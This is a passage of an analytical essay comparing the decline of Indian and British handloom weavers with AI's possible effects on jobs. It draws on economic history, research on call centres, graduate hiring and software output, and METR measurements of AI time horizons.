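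How much a weaver can ask for depends on who owns the yarn and who is in debt. Srinivasulu thinks independent weavers suffered most from power looms, because cheap machine-made cloth held down their prices while yarn and dyes became more expensive. Others still work for a master weaver.

Phansalkar says many sari sellers also lend weavers money at the start of the year and then have them weave at very low piece rates (a fixed payment for each sari). A weaver who owes money can't easily take the work to a buyer who pays more. Cheaper credit should help, and the government offers loans at 6 per cent interest. But it approved only about 40,000 of them between 2021 and June 2026, averaging some 70,000 rupees.

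Cooperatives were supposed to replace the master weaver, but Choudhary and colleagues found that belonging to one did not guarantee a higher income. They also surveyed 309 cooperatives and other weavers' collectives, 45 per cent of which had annual sales below a million rupees. Even if such a group paid out all its sales revenue as wages, it could give only about 14 people the median weaver's income.

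Selling online could let weavers reach customers without the trader, but few have managed it. Only 5 per cent of the collectives sold online, and only a quarter had internet access. A third of the weavers owned a smartphone. By June 2026, 4,186 weavers and artisans had signed up to the government's website for selling directly to consumers, about one for every 840 handloom workers.

Among weavers earning over 10,000 rupees a month, 52 per cent used some digital tools, compared with 33 per cent of those who earned less. A weaver with more money can more easily afford a phone and a data plan, so this doesn't show that going online raised anyone's pay. Choudhary and colleagues regard poverty as the main obstacle.

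### Did protection help weaving families?

Supporters of the policy say it kept skills alive and gave millions of people work they could do at home. Nearly nine in ten handlooms are in rural areas, and most of the workers are women, many of whom have few other ways to earn money. Critics say this work is a trap. Phansalkar writes that someone who weaves for a living outside the north-east can probably only "weave poverty".

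The critics are right about the pay, but 1,150 rupees a year is unlikely to be what keeps people at the loom. Low pay elsewhere, debt and the lack of other work at home are more likely reasons, which fits Nagar's view that the handloom's survival is a symptom of poverty. The older limits on mills may have done more to keep people weaving, but the effect of those limits is hard to estimate because small power looms took so much of the protected market.

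The work that weavers' children take up would be better evidence. The average weaver in the 2023 survey was 45, and 70 per cent were over 40, so many young people are probably choosing other work. Srinivasulu describes young weavers in towns becoming shop assistants, building workers and auto-rickshaw drivers because weaving is badly paid and insecure. These jobs are not well paid either, which suggests how little weaving offers them. When an MP asked whether low incomes were stopping weavers from passing the trade on, the ministry answered that the number of handloom households had risen, but that number doesn't show whether the children in those households weave.

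A useful survey would follow siblings from weaving families for ten or twenty years, compare the hourly earnings of those who stayed in weaving with those who left, and ask why people stayed. If those who left earned much more, and the others stayed because of debts or benefits they would lose by leaving, the critics would have a strong case. If those who left earned no more, or often came back, then protecting the trade probably did preserve the best work available to them. The survey could also compare weavers of the 11 reserved articles with weavers of similar cloth that power looms may legally make, which would help separate the law's effect from that of low wages elsewhere.

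The survey would have to report sons and daughters separately. Srinivasulu says that as independent weaving declined, men moved to the weaving towns while women took up rolling beedis, a cheap kind of cigarette. An average for all the children could rise because the sons had found better jobs, even if the daughters earned less than their mothers had at the loom.

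## Arguments that compare the weavers with workers facing AI

Acemoglu and Johnson, two of the three winners of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, have made the most detailed comparison between handloom weavers and workers facing AI. Their comparison is about Britain, and Indian columnists have borrowed from it.

### Cheap yarn, power looms and Ricardo

The argument starts from the fact that making cloth takes several steps. When machines took over spinning in Britain, somebody still had to weave the extra yarn by hand, so weavers earned well for about twenty years. The power loom then mechanised weaving too and ruined the weavers, who had no neighbouring hand trade to move into because spinning was already mechanised.

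Acemoglu and Johnson use this history to argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher output per worker eventually raises pay. Employers decide whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, which can fall even as average output per worker rises. Suppose an insurance office receives 100 claims a day and has ten clerks, who handle ten each. If software lets five clerks handle all 100, output per clerk doubles. But a sixth clerk would add nothing, so the office has no reason to hire one or to raise the other five's pay.

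Wages can still rise after automation. Lower prices may attract so many customers that the industry needs more people for the steps machines can't do, or customers may spend the money they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Neither effect helped British weavers much, partly because clothing was a small part of household spending. New kinds of work did more for wages, but they became common only after about 1850, when railways, heavy industry and modern factories needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs.

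Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Factory owners informally agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another local employer.

The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about whether machinery could reduce the demand for labour. In 1817 John Barton wrote to him that it could, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to his *Principles of Political Economy*, admitting that his opinion had changed considerably. In a letter that June he wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

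Nobody has found a record of what persuaded Ricardo. Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed his mind, because he had already considered and rejected Barton's reasoning. They point to the weavers' protests and to his seat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. They also note that the economic historian Joel Mokyr reads the chapter differently and thinks Ricardo still expected machinery to increase the demand for labour in the long run.

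Most of the power loom's damage also came after 1821, when handloom weavers still far outnumbered factory weavers. Handloom weavers' pay had already fallen, probably because the trade was overcrowded, and the power loom then prevented a recovery. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a short May 2026 restatement of the argument, gets this order wrong when it claims that the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and that weavers' wages collapsed as a result.

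AI could cause similar overcrowding. If AI takes over one kind of job and makes a neighbouring one more valuable, people will move into the neighbouring job and could push down its pay years before AI can do that job.

The restatement applies the same conditions to AI. If companies use it mainly to automate work, it could replace many people and make the remaining jobs worse, for example through closer surveillance. If they use it to create new tasks, workers are more likely to gain, provided they have enough bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson insist that companies and governments can choose between these two uses.

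India's weavers had even less of this help than Britain's. They also had less time between the arrival of cheap yarn in the 1820s and the arrival of large amounts of cheap cloth after 1840. Nagar's estimates show no growth in the number of Indian weavers over that period. So even workers who gain when AI automates a neighbouring step may not gain for long if AI automates their own step soon afterwards.

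### What happened to the spinners

Newer research casts strong doubt on an older history, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, which holds that weaving soon absorbed the British spinners whom machines had displaced. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population, nearly all of them women and children. The number of cotton handloom weavers grew by 132,000 between 1788 and 1820. Even if every new weaver had been a spinner, cotton weaving would have absorbed fewer than one spinner in five.

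Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. They include the replies of 1,563 parishes to an inquiry into poor relief, published in 1834. In 34 per cent of these parishes women could find little or only irregular work, and in 14 per cent they could find none. Schneider also traced a smaller group of places back to about 1770. Only one was short of work for women then, but half were by the 1830s.

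Machines were not the only cause. Humphries and Schneider (2018) note in *Stranded spinsters* that arable farms also needed fewer workers in the same period. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

The new weaving jobs mostly went to men in the northern textile districts, while the women who had lost spinning work lived all over the country. Humphries and Schneider complain that discussions of AI mention handloom weavers but overlook the spinners, who were a larger group. A modern equivalent might be someone who does a few hours of transcription or translation at home. If the orders stop, she loses income but may never be counted as unemployed.

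### Indian software as the next textile trade

Indian writers usually apply the comparison to information technology (IT) services, the business of writing and running software for other companies. Business Today's *'Textile-like decline in AI era'* (2025) quotes a startup founder as saying, "Textiles once made India rich. Then we lost it all." India did lose its hand spinning and most of its export trade in fine cloth. But its handloom weavers produced more cloth in 1940 than in 1900, and by then India also had one of the world's largest factory cotton industries.

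The Bloomberg columnist Andy Mukherjee made a more careful case in 2024, drawing on Acemoglu and Johnson. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and 300 by 1795, and Mukherjee thinks programming may be about to change in the same way. The column cites 2023 McKinsey research in which AI cut coding time by 35 to 45 per cent. Mukherjee accuses India's outsourcing companies of still believing in "Ricardo 1.0", the idea that new work will turn up for their engineers.

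Some of the history is wrong. Mukherjee says India's textile industry lost its battle 300 years ago, but in the 1720s Britain was still using the law to keep Indian cottons out. Mukherjee also says Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in a speech of 1819, but that speech was about low wages, and Ricardo was still defending machinery that year.

The 50,000 hours can't describe ordinary Indian spinning either. Nagar's average spinner made 37 pounds of yarn in a full working year, so 100 pounds would have taken about 6,800 hours at ten hours a day. Even the slowest spinner in Nagar's reports would have needed less than 20,000 hours, so the 50,000 must refer to very fine thread. The programming gain is also much smaller. Cutting the time by 45 per cent raises output per hour by about 80 per cent, whereas cutting it from 50,000 hours to 300 multiplies output per hour by more than 160. AI tools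 have improved a lot since 2023, but the programming research alone could not support the comparison.

In the 2025 column *Is GenAI causing a Manchester moment for IT services?*, Deshmukh, the vice-chairman of an Indian financial group, says that industrialists like Richard Arkwright used water-powered "spinning and weaving machines" and displaced India's handloom weavers. But Arkwright made his fortune in spinning, and almost all British cotton weaving was still done by hand in 1806. Machines like his threatened Indian spinners and eventually gave Indian weavers cheaper yarn.

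Deshmukh's business argument is stronger. Indian IT firms bill many clients for the time their engineers spend, so if AI halves that time, the firms lose half the revenue from those clients unless they order more work. The firms also own little of the technology, because American companies control the main platforms and data centres. Deshmukh wants the firms to develop their own products, and Mukherjee similarly wants them to invest in AI.

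The history of India's own cotton mills suggests that this could save the companies but not their employees' jobs. The mills eventually won half the home market by value but hired few of the people who had lost hand work.

Most Indian weavers switched to mill yarn and continued weaving, but two articles about AI and jobs group weavers with spinners. In *Vibe Coding's Challenge For India's IT Cos*, Balakrishnan (2025) compares AI coding tools with the spinning jenny, an English machine of the 1760s that let one person spin several threads at once. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it.) Balakrishnan says that cheap British textiles caused widespread unemployment among Indian spinners, weavers and artisans, without distinguishing between them. The column also quotes Gandhi, who counted weaving among the industries that belonged to the spinning wheel.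 The News Minute's *Will AI destroy jobs?* describes textile machinery that replaced "spinners and weavers" in the first phase of the Industrial Revolution.

The jenny is still a useful comparison, because poor people could own one. In 1780 English cotton spinners told Parliament that jennies were in the hands of the poor, while the larger patent machines mostly belonged to the rich. An Indian programmer who uses AI to do more work for the same clients is much like an English spinner with a jenny. But Indian spinners had no jennies, and they lost their customers to people with better machines. If foreign clients use AI to write the code themselves, the programmer will lose customers as the Indian spinners did.

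Balakrishnan hopes for another opportunity like Y2K, when companies needed huge numbers of programmers to correct two-digit dates before 2000. That work made India's IT firms into giants, but programmers had to do it by hand. A new software boom would help programmers only if it created work that AI could not do more cheaply.

All these columns overlook that the IT industry depends far more on exports than the weavers did, which makes the weavers' survival less reassuring for IT workers. Balakrishnan puts the industry's export revenue at around $200 billion, and Mukherjee puts its total size at $250 billion, so exports may be about four-fifths of its sales. Indian looms exported less than 5 per cent of their cloth. Handloom weaving survived because millions of Indians kept buying the cloth, and software exporters have no comparably important home market. Dacca's export trade, which practically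 ended within about twenty years, is a closer parallel than Indian weaving as a whole. So far the worst forecasts have not come true. The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the industry is holding up, although AI is making life harder for many graduates.

### The hopeful reading

Many handloom weavers stayed in business by making cloth that power looms could not make cheaply. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that people will keep a niche even if machines can produce nearly everything, because some things will still be scarce. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas called this niche the "relational sector", meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement.

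One of Imas's examples is Starbucks, which began hiring more baristas after years of cutting staff and automating, because customers valued the human details, Fortune (2026) reports. Imas also ran an art experiment with a colleague, Mandel. *What Will Be Scarce?*, Velikov's summary of the essay, reports that AI involvement destroyed the extra value people placed on exclusive work. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI-generated products are flooding online marketplaces but shoppers prefer human-made ones.

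Handlooms kept their niche mostly because patterned cloth was expensive to weave on a power loom, rather than because buyers preferred handwork. Shoppers who avoid AI products today may do so only because they find them worse, in which case the preference could disappear as AI improves. A better test would be whether they still pay more for human work when they can't tell the two apart without a label. Some buyers of handwoven saris do, but most handloom households earn very little, so a taste for handwork can keep people employed but poorly paid.

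Cheaper inputs are another source of hope. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, Johnson and the economist David Autor suggest that AI could help people without a four-year degree do more expert work. Autor cites a study in which clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to record high-quality images. Heating and air-conditioning technicians can now ask an AI tool about problems that used to require a phone call to an expert. The technician is like a weaver with cheap yarn, and the expert is like the spinner. But weavers gained from cheap yarn only when the price of their cloth did not fall by as much, and technicians would likewise gain only if their fees did not fall by as much as their costs.

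Customers would probably gain from AI, as Indian cloth buyers did from machine-made cloth. AI could make advice or software affordable for people who now go without. Lower prices would be small compensation for someone who lost a job selling that advice.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) denies that the Industrial Revolution was a disaster for British workers in general. Employment grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. Wages rose slowly, but no more slowly than in the previous half-century, and the article blames high food prices on war and grain tariffs. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) also rejects the pessimistic account.

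National totals like these can rise while particular trades collapse. The Economist goes too far in claiming that new technology has never left large numbers of people unemployed for a long time, because Schneider's parish reports are good evidence that it did. Total employment would be an even worse guide to how weavers fared in India, since a weaver who took up badly paid farm work still had a job.

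### How AI could differ from a loom

Some hopeful writers admit that the past may not be much help in predicting how AI will affect jobs. The Times of India's *Can India turn AI threat into its next IT boom?* lists the factory, mining and engineering jobs that followed earlier machines, then says that concern about AI seems justified.

A power loom could only weave, so it did not compete for the farm work that former weavers took up. Anton Korinek, an economist quoted in Knowable Magazine, warns that artificial general intelligence could perform any cognitive task, leaving people few jobs to move to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces many of the disagreements among economists to whether they expect AI eventually to do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. Textile history can't settle that question, because no textile machine came close to doing nearly all valuable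 work.

AI can also spread much faster than power looms, which took decades to become common. Manufacturers had to build each loom and find a factory for it, whereas an AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day. Weavers often had years to change their products, and their children could choose another trade.

India's Economic Survey 2024-25, in *Labour in the AI Era*, treated speed as less of a concern. It argued in early 2025 that unreliable systems and poor infrastructure would slow adoption and give India time to build up training and safety nets. The Survey also says that India needs 7.85 million new non-farm jobs every year until 2030, and even a slow loss of office work would make that target harder to meet.

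Workers facing AI may also keep their niches for less time than the weavers did. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical study, starts from the fact that AI learns from data and that people produce data when they work. In its model, workers who move to a new task help to train their own replacement. Weavers' work did not train power looms in this way. British manufacturers had Forbes Watson's volumes of Indian cloth samples to copy, but they still mostly exported plain cloth. In the model, automation also slows down eventually, and the share of tasks left to people falls more and more gradually.

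*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what would happen to pay if AI could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. Computers would take over everything essential to economic growth, such as producing energy and advancing science. People might keep some other work, perhaps in crafts, hospitality or design, but nobody would pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work.

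Suppose a computer needs 500 units of computing power to do a translator's daily work, and each unit is worth 50 cents in other uses. The translator can earn at most $250 a day. If better software needs only 100 units, the limit falls to $50. Weavers of plain cloth faced a similar limit, because they could not charge more than the price of imports. Restrepo assumes that the software improvements eventually stop, so the limit settles above zero.

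In this model, people's share of total income approaches zero even if nobody's pay falls. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing power and computers supply another 100, people receive about half the income. Once computers supply 9,900 units, people receive about 1 per cent. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI, but almost all the growth would go to the owners of computers.

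Imas and Restrepo disagree about whether a machine can ever fully replace human involvement. Restrepo treats a therapist's "human touch" as something that enough computing power could make up for. If some buyers want a person regardless of how well the machine performs, the limit that machines place on pay does not apply to the workers those buyers hire. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers whether such preferences could stop labour's share of income from falling towards zero, as it does in standard models of full automation.

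History may still be the best evidence available. Schneider and a co-author argue in another paper that it is the only way to study the long-term effects of new technology, and that nothing since the first Industrial Revolution may have matched its scale. Even if AI can eventually do everything, it will probably be able to do some tasks before others, and the weavers' experience is most relevant to the period when it can do only some.

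### When the weavers are a useful guide

Many jobs combine a spinner's position with a weaver's. Suppose a programmer spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and the rest finding out what clients need, testing the result and fixing problems. If AI halves the coding time, the whole job takes 20 per cent less time. Unlike a hand spinner, who had only yarn to sell, the programmer can sell the other work along with cheaper code.

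The table lists six conditions that help determine whether the handloom weavers' experience is a good guide to how AI will affect a particular job. Where it is a poor guide, workers could do better or worse than the weavers did.

| Condition | What happened in textiles | A good guide if | A poor guide if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner or weaver | Mill yarn replaced what spinners sold and cut weavers' costs | AI supplies something the worker uses, and customers still pay the worker for the finished job | AI supplies the very thing the worker sells, as mills did to hand spinners |
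| Response to lower prices | From 1900 to 1940, handloom output rose by 70 per cent, but output per weaver more than doubled | Sales grow more slowly than output per worker | Sales grow at least as fast as output per worker, so the number of jobs holds up |
| Value of human work | Handlooms kept patterned cloth mainly because power looms made it expensively | Buyers choose people only where AI is worse or costs more | Buyers pay extra for human work even when AI does it equally well |
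| Other jobs | Most former weavers probably went into farming, where pay was low | People who leave mostly find worse-paid work that AI has not entered | They soon find equally good work, or AI takes over the alternatives too |
| Ownership | Many weavers owned a loom but depended on master weavers for yarn and sales | Workers can afford the tools but depend on someone else for orders | Workers own a large share of the AI business, or AI no longer needs them to operate it |
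| Trade rules | London decided India's tariffs, and Indian mills also competed with hand workers | The workers' government cannot control imports of AI services, and local firms use AI to replace them too | Their government can slow adoption or tax the gains and support those who lose work |

The first condition matters most. A worker who sells only what AI now makes gains little from owning the tools, and hand spinners would have lost their customers to Indian mills even behind a high tariff. For other workers, the response to lower prices probably matters more than the remaining conditions. Measuring it requires figures for both sales and jobs, because the two can move in opposite directions.

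Foreign trade rules probably matter more to Indian software workers than India's own. India could tax imported AI services, but that would raise costs for Indian companies that use them, much as a duty on yarn raised costs for weavers. It also wouldn't keep an American bank buying code from Bangalore. Similarly, no Indian tariff could have reopened the English market after Parliament shut out Indian cottons in the early eighteenth century.

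## Employment and business data on AI: do the weavers' conditions hold?

The work that foreign companies send to India's information technology industry, such as software development and payroll, is among the easiest for AI to take over. The Economist reports that around six million Indians work in the industry, about 1 per cent of the workforce, while Rest of World, a publication on technology outside the West, puts direct employment at five million. These estimates are too rough to show whether the industry has begun to shrink.

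### Graduate hiring in India

The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) reports that Indian IT companies have made substantial cuts to entry-level jobs, and attributes this to both automation and over-hiring after the pandemic. It also reports that fewer employees are leaving, which alone could remove many openings. Suppose a company replaces every employee who leaves. If 20,000 leave one year and 12,000 the next, graduates find 40 per cent fewer openings in the second year, even though AI has not replaced anyone.

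A white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras looks at tasks instead of headcounts. According to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), the researchers examined outsourcing, manufacturing, finance, law, software and several other fields. In some jobs AI now does most of the work and a person mainly checks the results, while in others the person still does most of the work and uses AI as a tool. The researchers found that every job in their sample had changed but none had simply disappeared. This may be weak evidence that jobs are safe, because a study of existing jobs can easily miss the ones that have gone. The researchers also present their categories as hypotheses to test, so the paper can't show how many Indians fall into each one.

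There is even less evidence on pay. Experts told Rest of World that IT workers who learn new skills will probably keep earning good salaries, but that is a forecast rather than wage data.

### Call centres

The data on call centres are better. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). Revelio, a workforce-data company, has figures for 70 quarters since 2009. Employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

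The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots became common. That timing is weak evidence by itself, but Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Since then, call centres have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. High interest rates or a weak economy should have hurt both, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. A correction after heavy pandemic hiring in call centres could explain some of it.

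Outsourcing doesn't easily explain a worldwide fall either. If an American company closes a call centre in Ohio and hires the same number of people in Manila, the global total stays the same. But outsourcing can hide job losses from a company's own records. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia ended an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI. Hundreds of people lost their jobs, but the bank recorded no formal layoffs. Similarly, a master weaver could stop supplying yarn to contract weavers without dismissing anyone.

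The Philippines is an important exception. Contact centres and business-process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7 per cent increase to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J. C. Punongbayan. Employment nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

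These figures and Revelio's can both be true. The Philippines may be taking a larger share of a shrinking global total, much as Sholapur gained looms that villages lost. The Philippine figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the steepest global decline.

Researchers disagree about why the Philippine industry is growing. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia told Fortune (2026) that AI may make it easier to hire across borders by reducing language barriers. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, suggested instead that AI may not yet be good enough to replace the workers. Better AI could bring the Philippines more work if Harrington is right, but it will remove what protects the existing jobs if Shestakofsky is.

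Rising productivity also makes it harder for employment to keep growing. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. If every worker in the Philippine industry had gained that much in 2025, the industry would have needed about 19 per cent more work to increase employment by 3.7 per cent (1.15 × 1.037 = 1.19). The actual gain is unknown, but the same arithmetic applies to weavers with flying shuttles.

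The industry has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects an unrealistic plan, since the old target required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year and the new one requires about 4 per cent.

Revelio also tracked call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs. Only 10.8 per cent went into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This partly matches the experience of Indian weavers, who mostly left for low-paid farm work. But people also left call centres for worse-paid jobs before chatbots existed, and many of these workers may have left by choice. Other office work in these countries is also growing, whereas output per person on Indian farms was not.

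### Young workers in the United States

American payroll records show a widening gap between young workers in different occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, to compare occupations by AI exposure. Exposure is roughly the share of a job's tasks that current AI systems can perform or speed up.

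The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) covers millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a Chinese account of the revision, puts the gap for young workers in July 2025 at about 15 per cent by the same measure.

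A 19 per cent gap is a relative fall in young workers' employment, which, as with deindustrialization, need not be an absolute one. It does not mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. Suppose the exposed and less-exposed groups each start with 100 workers. If the less-exposed group grows to 110, the gap leaves 89 in the exposed group. If the less-exposed group grows to 125, the exposed group has 101, one more than it started with.

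The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing jobs. Base pay has changed little. This resembles the handloom trade between 1900 and 1940, when the number of weavers fell but the recorded earnings of those who remained did not. Payroll records can't show what happened to people who weren't hired, just as records of weavers' earnings omit those who had left the trade.

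The distinction between spinners and weavers also fits these data fairly well. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where AI mainly helps people do their work.

The researchers tested several explanations other than AI. The gap remains when they control for exposure to rising interest rates, so higher borrowing costs are unlikely to be the main cause. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, which weakens the case that over-hiring by technology companies explains it.

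But there are good reasons not to attribute the whole 19 per cent to AI. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The 2025 version found a 16 per cent relative decline after controlling for changes that affected whole firms. According to the Chinese account, results with such controls are more sensitive to the choice of model in the revised version. The researchers call their findings early, descriptive indicators.

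Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare summer 2026 with earlier summers. They defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

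This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead adds to the gap in programming but not to unemployment. But the lack of a rise in unemployment counts against claims that AI has already shut a whole class of graduates out of work. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations suited to remote work. Remote jobs are easier to move abroad, so outsourcing might explain part of that difference, although the payroll gap remains after controlling for remote work.

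Evidence from other countries is more encouraging. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare the foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. It identifies the adopters by their advertisements for work involving AI. Junior workers became a smaller share of employees at the adopters, mainly because senior employment grew. If a branch has 40 junior and 60 senior employees and hires 10 more senior people, the junior share falls from 40 to about 36 per cent without any junior losing a job.

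Companies that adopt AI could be growing by taking business from competitors. Early users of the flying shuttle also sold more cloth until their neighbours adopted it too. A study of adopters alone therefore can't show whether employment grew across an industry.

Few American workers think they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 6 per cent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. This is useful evidence against mass dismissals, but such a survey can't count jobs that employers never advertised, and workers who lost a job may not know why.

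### More code, but not much more software

Programmers are the closest modern equivalent to weavers with faster tools, and researchers can measure their output unusually well. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

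The table shows average output after adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

| What the researchers counted | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
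| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to delays at the stages where people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one is a poor substitute for the other.

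A simplified version of their model illustrates what that figure implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and weighted equally. The output of that stage is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The actual gains in commits were larger partly because newer agents also do some of the later work.

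Reviewers are in something like the position of weavers when mill yarn became cheap, because more code gives them more work. That advantage will last only while AI remains a poor substitute for them. An earlier study by Daniotti and three co-authors (2025) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States and had raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. Its results suggested that experienced programmers captured nearly all of the gain.

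The 30 per cent figure is less alarming for programmers' jobs than the 180 per cent figure. Handloom weavers' output per person rose by about 130 per cent between 1900 and 1940, but sales rose by only 70 per cent. If customers mainly pay for finished software and each programmer finishes 30 per cent more of it, sales would have to rise by 30 per cent to keep everyone in work.

The study can't show whether sales will rise that much. It measures what developers produced after adopting AI, not how much more software customers would buy if it became cheaper or how many programmers companies would employ. Demand for programmers could fall despite the bottlenecks if customers wanted little extra software, or grow despite the modest rise in releases if lower prices attracted enough new customers.

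The study's closest evidence on demand is its data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps generally increased from mid-2025, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores, and a growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience. The Koshtis who burned their flying shuttles had a similar problem, because they could make more cloth but couldn't sell it.

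Apps are a poor guide to the market for Indian IT services, though. A bank that pays for a new payments system cares little about app-store downloads, and the study does not cover software that companies use internally. Some of the gap between code and releases could also be a delay, because autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026). No one has yet measured whether demand for software is inelastic, as demand for handloom cloth was, among the customers who matter most to India.

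### How fast AI is moving into longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, which would be about a tenfold increase in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

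The number of power looms in Britain grew about sevenfold between 1820 and 1833. That figure counts machines manufacturers installed, so it isn't directly comparable to measures of what AI can do. An AI system that can complete a 27-hour task displaces nobody until an employer uses it for such work. Still, a programmer who moves to harder tasks to stay ahead of AI may keep that advantage for months, whereas many weavers had years.

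The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact length in hours. METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people took to complete it, and some tasks have few successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

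Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Recent models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so this mainly makes comparisons with early models less reliable.

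Ordinary work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. This gap is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for three days. Naam also reports that, from June to October, the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, so progress in ordinary work may lag behind progress on tests.

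### Work that stays with people

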